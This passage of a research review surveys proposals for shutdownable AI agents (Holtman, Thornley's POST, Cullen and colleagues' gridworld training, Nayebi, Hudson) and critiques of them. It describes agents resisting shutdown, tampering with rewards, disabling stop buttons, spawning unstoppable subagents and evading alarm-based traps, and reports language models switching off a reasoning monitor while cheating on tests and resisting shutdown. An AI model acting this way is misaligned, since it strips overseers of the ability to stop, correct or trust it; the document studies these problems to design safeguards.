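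Compensation handles contrary evidence better. After a press, the compensated agent maximises its shutdown utility, so it has a reason to shut down. The constant-reward agent gets $c$ whatever it does, so it has no reason to resist or obey, and it might keep working by default. Designers who rely on disbelief therefore need a separate mechanism that stops the agent without its cooperation, and Holtman builds one in. In return, his agent still has a well-defined plan when it is certain in advance that someone will press the button. The compensating term and the constant reward both stop guiding the agent in that case.

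Every method leads the agent to accept some bad bets. Suppose that $Z$ in the earlier bet is a button press whose probability the agent can't change. The disbeliever, the constant-reward agent and the compensated agent will all accept the bet. Holtman's agent will refuse it, because people press the button in the planning world too, and it would have to pay. But it will sign a contract that pays it 1 if it finishes a job and fines it 100 if it doesn't, even though a press will almost certainly stop it before it finishes. In the planning world, it keeps working after the press and finishes on time. So Holtman's agent predicts the press correctly and is wrong only about the consequences of obeying it. That seems an improvement, since designers could forbid contracts of this sort more easily than every bet that might depend on the button.

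None of these methods by itself gives the agent a reason to maintain its shutdown mechanism, because the agent plans as if the mechanism will never stop it. Holtman's paperclip agent is indifferent to the signal from its input terminal but not to the terminal itself, which contains spare parts and metal it could use. Holtman suggests keeping the terminal far from the factory and supplying the agent with cheaper parts and metal nearby. The corrective reward in his 2019 design did give the agent some reason to protect the arrangement.

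The processor needs protection as well, since it runs the software that stops the agent. An agent that gets its reward from a sensor reading may try to write a huge number directly into the processor's input, and wreck that software in the process. Holtman would cap the reward so that the agent can never expect to gain more than $B$ in total by tampering. He would also surround the processor with alarms that impose a fine of 200$B$. Even if the agent had a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms, it would expect to gain at most 0.99$B$ and to lose 0.01 × 200$B$ = 2$B$, so it would leave the processor alone. He doesn't recommend raising the fine much further, because the agent might then devote so many resources to defences around the alarmed area that it endangers bystanders.

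His other safeguard takes advantage of the agent's disbelief. Designers set up a button that gives the agent a reward greater than $B$, and protect it with alarms that carry a smaller penalty than those around the processor. An agent that finds an easy way to fool the alarms will try this button first. Pressing it also shuts the agent down in the real world, but this shutdown doesn't happen in the planning world, so the agent has no reason to disable the trap beforehand.

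The trap doesn't help with subagents. A subagent that Holtman's agent builds will be designed to do well in the planning world, where a stop mechanism has no value, so it is unlikely to have one. The limit on expected utility does take subagents into account, and it may stop the agent before it finishes building a very powerful one. But if the agent exceeds the limit only after the subagent has started, the mechanism stops the agent and leaves the subagent running. Holtman considers the general problem of stopping such subagents unsolved.

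## Designs that give up a single compensated utility

A compensating term makes up for whatever the agent expects to lose in a shutdown, including losses that designers want it to avoid, such as those caused by machines that ignore the shutdown button. Three recent designs do without this kind of compensation. Elliott Thornley's agents have no preference between a shorter and a longer life, so designers need no term to balance the two. Aran Nayebi makes obedience a separate objective that outweighs any task, and has subagents inherit it. Rubi Hudson gives an agent that accepts a change to its goal the reward it would have received for refusing, plus a small bonus.

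### Lacking a preference

Suppose a fact-finding agent sometimes picks a short run with 3 facts and sometimes a long run with 4. It might be indifferent between them, or it might lack a preference, and adding a fact to the long run would show which. An indifferent agent will now always choose the long run, while an agent that lacks a preference will keep choosing at random.

Because indifference is fragile in this way, a useful agent has many reasons to care about the shutdown button in Thornley's earlier theorems. Those theorems assume that the agent can compare any two prospects. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops that assumption and proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent usually has a preference between two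 trajectories of the same length, but it never has one between trajectories of different lengths, no matter how much designers improve one of them.

Preference here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Gaps in an agent's preferences could make it exploitable. An agent with a short run of 4 facts might swap it for a long run of 5, then swap that for a short run of 3, ending up worse off. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, for example by never accepting an option worse than one it has given up. Some philosophers consider such a policy irrational, but designers only need it to be possible.

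### Ignoring the odds of shutdown

An agent that chooses at random between lengths sounds as if it would resist shutdown half the time. That could happen if each option led to a known length. In the real world, though, almost any plan leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. For such cases Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+. If plans $X$ and $Y$ both give a positive probability to each length in the same finite set $L$, and to no other length, the agent always chooses $X$ over $Y$ when

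$$\sum_{l \in L} u_l(X) > \sum_{l \in L} u_l(Y)$$

where $u_l(X)$ is the utility it expects from $X$ if its life has length $l$. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear in the formula. (Designers can still give some lengths more weight than others, by choosing the scale of $u_l$ for each length.)

Suppose a factory robot will run for either one day or two, and can use some of its time to block its stop button.

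| Plan | Output in a one-day life | Output in a two-day life | Chance of a one-day life | Expected output | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 90% | 11 | 30 |
| Block it | 9 | 19 | 1% | 18.9 | 28 |

A robot that maximises expected output blocks the button, but one that follows Neutrality+ leaves it alone, because blocking reduces output whether or not the robot has to stop early. The Neutrality+ robot also takes into account how well it does if it has to stop early, whereas the compensated agent plans only for the case where the button isn't pressed.

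Hudson objects that such an agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Even if the robot is 99.99% sure that it will stop tonight, it gives the two-day life a full share of the sum, so it would give up all 10 units of today's output to raise the output of a two-day life from 20 to 31. This is another of the bad bets that indifferent agents make.

Neutrality+ doesn't prevent the agent from managing the news either. Suppose that a robot makes 10 units in a long life and 2 in a short one if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. If people press the shutdown button at random, the robot's expected output in a long life plus its expected output in a short one is 5 + 1 = 6. If the robot builds an arm that presses the button only on tails, every long life follows heads and every short one follows tails. The sum is then 10 + 0 = 10, so the robot has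 a reason to build the arm.

The rule also doesn't make subagents stoppable. A helper that keeps working after the robot stops adds to the output of a short life, so the robot may prefer a helper that ignores the shutdown button. Thornley argues that people would probably notice such a helper, because the robot won't give up anything to hide it merely to make an early shutdown less likely. But people who found the helper might dismantle it, which would reduce output in a life of any length, so the robot could still have a reason to hide it.

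### Training an agent to choose at random

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to satisfy POST in small gridworlds with coins to collect. In one example, the agent has two moves before it shuts down, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button that delays shutdown by one move, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead.

The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row without remembering earlier rounds. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ gives the reward

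$$\beta^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where $k$ is the number of available lengths, $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen the present length, $m$ is the most it could collect in a life of that length, and $\beta$ is a constant below 1. Dividing by $m$ makes the 2-point coin in a short life worth as much as the 4-point coin in a long one. The power of $\beta$ penalises repetition. If $\beta$ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long life ten times running, another long life multiplies its reward by 0.59, while a short one multiplies it by 1.69. Since the agent can't remember what it chose before, it can't alternate deliberately, and its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect all it can.

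Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, the entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. They defined usefulness as the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. They trained two kinds of reinforcement learner on 976 gridworlds for 100 million steps each, then tested them on 200 gridworlds with new layouts. They also fine-tuned a language model on 400 written descriptions of similar situations, each with five possible courses of action.

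| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learner (PPO) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learner (A2C) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

An entropy of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, and 0.96 to about 62 to 38. The reinforcement learners were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained to collect coins in the ordinary way. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the learners from overfitting to the training layouts. These results are encouraging because the method might easily have made the agents worse at finding coins or failed on new layouts.

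The experiments test POST, but they don't test whether the agents accept shutdown. In these gridworlds, a perfectly neutral agent presses the shutdown-delay button half the time. Designers need the argument from POST to Neutrality+ to conclude that such an agent would not interfere with a real stop button, and that argument relies on conditions the experiments didn't measure.

### What neutrality sacrifices

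Thorstad argues that this kind of safety gives up too much. If pressing the delay button lets the agent collect far more coins, a neutral agent still presses it only half the time, and the loss can be made arbitrarily large by adding coins to the longer life. He compares the agent to someone who argues against paying taxes on the grounds that, whether or not they go to jail, they will have more money if they don't pay. This argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

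The loss can be any number of coins, but it is limited as a proportion of what is possible. In the example above, a perfectly neutral and useful agent averages ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3 coins, against 4 for an agent that always presses the button. If the distant coin were worth 1,000, the averages would be 501 and 1,000. With two lengths, the neutral agent gets at least half of what is possible, and with $k$ lengths it gets at least $1/k$. That minimum could be very small for an agent that might run for thousands of steps.

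Cullen and colleagues accept that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They reject this measure because an agent would have to prefer longer lives to do well on it, and an agent with that preference is liable to resist shutdown. They also rely on Neutrality+ to make agents useful outside these gridworlds, where agents rarely choose directly between longer and shorter lives.

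This is a reasonable reply to the gridworld example, but it doesn't remove the drawback. Suppose the factory robot has to recharge its battery to work a second day, and a flat battery counts as a shutdown. The robot ignores the fact that recharging makes a long life more likely, but still counts the production time it loses. It would presumably let the battery run down unless somebody gave it another reason to recharge. Whether the training is worth using despite this drawback depends on how likely the agent is to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments have not established that this is likely.

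### Ranking obedience above the task

Designers might instead keep the agent's preferences complete but give it non-Archimedean utilities, under which no amount of a less important good can make up for losing a more important one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines such utilities with incomplete preferences. It treats each act as a pair, a shutdown instruction and a task action, and requires that preferences about one not depend on preferences about the other.

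Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins with a negative result. Consider environments with three features:

- a shutdown action that gives a reward of zero forever after
- a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward
- catastrophic states that people hate but that the agent's reward function scores as positive.

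He proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across all such environments. The agent won't shut down if it expects any positive reward from continuing. It will tamper whenever it can. With a discount factor of 0.9 and genuine rewards of at most 1, its total discounted reward without tampering is at most 10, while tampering to get a constant reward of 2.1 yields 21. It will also pass through a catastrophic state if a large enough reward lies beyond it.

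These assumptions exclude the methods designers would use to avoid the problem. The reward after shutdown is fixed at zero, so there can be no compensating term. The agent also values whatever reward it will receive after tampering, unlike Holtman's agent, which judges a change to its reward function by its current one.

Nayebi then gives the agent five objectives, in descending order of weight:

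1. **Deference.** It gets +1 for waiting for a person's approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses reward if it changes the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It pays a penalty based on attainable utility preservation, adapted to an agent that can't observe everything.
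5. **The task.** It gets an ordinary task reward between −$B$ and $B$.

A strict ranking would consult the task only to break ties among the other four. Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, but the agent actually maximises a weighted sum, $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with weights far enough apart to have the same effect. The main conditions are

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

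where $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest impact penalty other than zero. If $B$ is 10 and $|c_{\min}|$ is 0.1, weights of 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy them. Acting without approval then loses the agent 2 × 313 = 626 on deference, and it could gain at most 625 on truthfulness, impact and the task together.

The agent still has a single utility function. It avoids the negative result because that function rewards waiting directly and because the one-step game in which Nayebi proves exact obedience has no tampering action.

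The low-impact term comes fourth, but it still outweighs the task. With these weights, the smallest possible impact incurs a penalty of 20.1, while the task can never make a difference of more than 20, so no success at the task can offset any measurable side effect. The proof assumes that the agent can always find a truthful message that leads to no impact penalty, which is hard to reconcile with a task that is supposed to change something. Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about an agent that does nothing useful seems to apply here too.

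### What Nayebi's guarantees assume

The agent asks for approval before every action, so its usefulness depends on how quickly people answer, and its safety depends on how well they judge. Nayebi gives an example in which a careless overseer approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth and does as the overseer says, but each approved action is worth −2 to people, while shutting down would have been worth −1. To prove that people benefit on average, he adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

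For tasks with several steps, he lets the agent create subagents, but the action that creates one copies the five objectives into it, so the design meets the requirement about subagents by assumption. He proves that if someone could alter a subagent afterwards, no general procedure could decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave. Designers could still check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

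The theorem for several steps also allows for errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning. But it requires each safety margin to be larger than

$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5)$$

because an agent might accept a loss now for a gain later. Nayebi concludes that suitable weights exist when the discount factor γ is below one third, in the most favourable case, and suggests limiting the size of rewards for more patient agents. By his own definitions, the range is narrower. The margin for low impact is less than $\alpha_4$, while the four safety weights add up to more than $4\alpha_4$, so the condition fails unless γ is below one ninth. Limiting the task reward doesn't help, since the four safety weights are enough to break the condition.

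An agent with a discount factor of 0.1 values a reward three steps away at a thousandth of an immediate one. The bound on its chance of misbehaving also becomes about ten times weaker with each extra step. Over ten steps, the bound is the combined error multiplied by roughly a billion and divided by the safety margins. The theorem therefore guarantees very little about an agent that plans ahead, and designers would need a different proof to cover a long project.

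### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation modifies almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates, including shutdown, sent through channels the designers have chosen. The designers first let the agent refuse an update without losing anything, so it has no reason to put effort into disabling a shutdown button or deceiving an operator.

They then replace the agent's reward. Let $a_0$ be an action taken while refusing updates and $a_1$ the same action taken while accepting them. The new reward is

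$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \delta \cdot [\,i=1\,]$$

where $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the Q-value of the action under the original goal if the agent refuses, and δ is a small bonus for accepting. The agent gets this reward as soon as it has chosen, before the action takes effect, and gives no weight to later rewards. Its foresight is all in the Q-value, which covers everything the original goal would have gained later.

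The box robot described earlier has a 50% chance of receiving a stop command and can spend four steps unplugging the button's transmitter. The values for δ = 1 are as follows.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch the box, refuse to stop | 40 | 40 |
| Fetch the box, accept | 20 | **41** |
| Unplug first, refuse | 36 | 36 |
| Unplug first, accept | 36 | 37 |

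The robot fetches the box and stops if someone tells it to.

The transformation requires estimating only the value of refusing, whereas a compensating term requires two estimates. It also makes the agent prefer to accept, instead of leaving it indifferent. Hudson adds that Holtman's correction had trouble with agents that are part of the world they reason about, while this construction allows for an agent that knows it exists.

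Like Holtman's agent with the false planning world, the transformed agent plans as if it will keep working after a stop command. So it should have no reason to manage the news, but it would sign a contract that fines it for unfinished work.

The construction shares other limits with earlier ones. The agent may still disable the button if it loses nothing by doing so. The original goal must not include its own preservation as an end in itself. The proof that performance doesn't suffer before an update also assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. To cover subagents, Hudson subtracts a large penalty for any action that creates an agent without this property, which requires a list of such actions. As a rough first version, he suggests including any action that trains a neural network on an unsuitable goal.

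Letting the agent refuse is also risky, because if training leaves it with the original goal instead of the transformed one, it can refuse to be corrected.

### Two rooms and an orchard

Hudson tested the idea in two gridworlds. In one, the agent has to cross two tiles on its way to a goal worth 32 points, and each tile shuts it down with 90% probability. One tile represents an approved shutdown channel and the other an unapproved one. Each tile has its own button that disables it. The agent should disable the unapproved tile and accept shutdown from the approved one. Hudson trained each version 64 times. The table shows results with both tiles active.

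| Version | Accepted shutdown | Reached the goal | Disabled the approved tile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 6% | 88% | 11% |
| 128 points for accepting | 9% | 86% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 48% | 63% |
| Transformed | 89% | 11% | 3% |

The transformed agent accepted almost every shutdown it could have received. The agent that couldn't refuse usually disabled the tile, as one would expect.

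In theory, the agent that received 128 points for accepting shutdown should have stepped back onto the approved tile until a shutdown signal arrived. Instead it went to the goal, and when a signal did arrive, it usually refused to shut down, giving up 128 points for 32. Before the main training, Hudson had trained all the agents on examples of refusing, and this one seems never to have unlearned it. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what such a reward encourages. The transformed agent had the same early training and did learn to accept, which suggests that its reward is easier to learn from.

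In the other gridworld, the agent gets a point for each piece of fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it usually triggers an update that makes the agent pick only ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, the ordinary agent refused an update in 95% of runs, while the transformed agent accepted one in 98%. An agent that couldn't refuse updates picked an average of only 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit, compared with about 8 for the ordinary agent, but it kept picking unsupervised unripe fruit.

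Here a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation, with 96% acceptance. When fruit was scarce, acceptance fell to 74%, against 95% for the transformed agent. Hudson reports in the main text that the agent given this reward often ignored ripe fruit next to it to look for supervised fruit, but reports in the appendix that it didn't do this.

He also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had to cheat on impossible programming tests while a monitor watched their reasoning. When they could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% with the transformed one. But the prompt for the transformed goal included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor without actually doing it, so they may only have been following that instruction.

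### Whether trained systems maximise utility

All three designs respond to problems that researchers derived for agents with consistent preferences. Thorstad doubts that those results describe the systems people train. Among other arguments, he disputes one that Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made in 2023 about an agent that can shut down or keep going in an unfamiliar situation. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. For each such function that favours shutdown, one can swap the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, and a patient agent will then avoid shutdown. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of reward functions that favour shutdown.

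Thorstad replies that this treats training as if it had no effect on unfamiliar cases. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, a model that has learned to respect stop requests is likely to respect one in a new setting. This is a strong objection to the assumption of equal likelihood, but it assumes the agent learned the right lesson from the familiar cases.

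He also thinks that theorems about the button overlook the effect of a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent may likewise prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once someone has asked it to. A person's request is also evidence that continuing might be dangerous. Like his argument about an agent's other goals, this one assumes that the agent cares what people want.

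Experiments on language models don't settle the question. In the test where three models resisted shutdown in most runs, Thorstad reports that an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over every other one reduced its resistance to 2%. These results count against a fixed desire to finish the task, which wouldn't normally depend so much on wording. They count less against utility functions in general, because one could describe the same behaviour as maximising a utility function that gives weight to instructions.

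Hudson expects his method to help even if a trained system doesn't pursue a goal in the theoretical sense, because training would still reinforce accepting updates and would never reinforce giving anything up to avoid them. Cullen and colleagues define preferences by what an agent chooses, so they can train for POST without knowing what goes on inside the agent. Neutrality+ requires more, because the agent's choices between uncertain prospects must be consistent with one another in the way the proof assumes. Nayebi's guarantees depend most on the theoretical model, because they require near-optimal planning. Hudson's agents with the 128-point reward fell far short of that standard in a two-room world.
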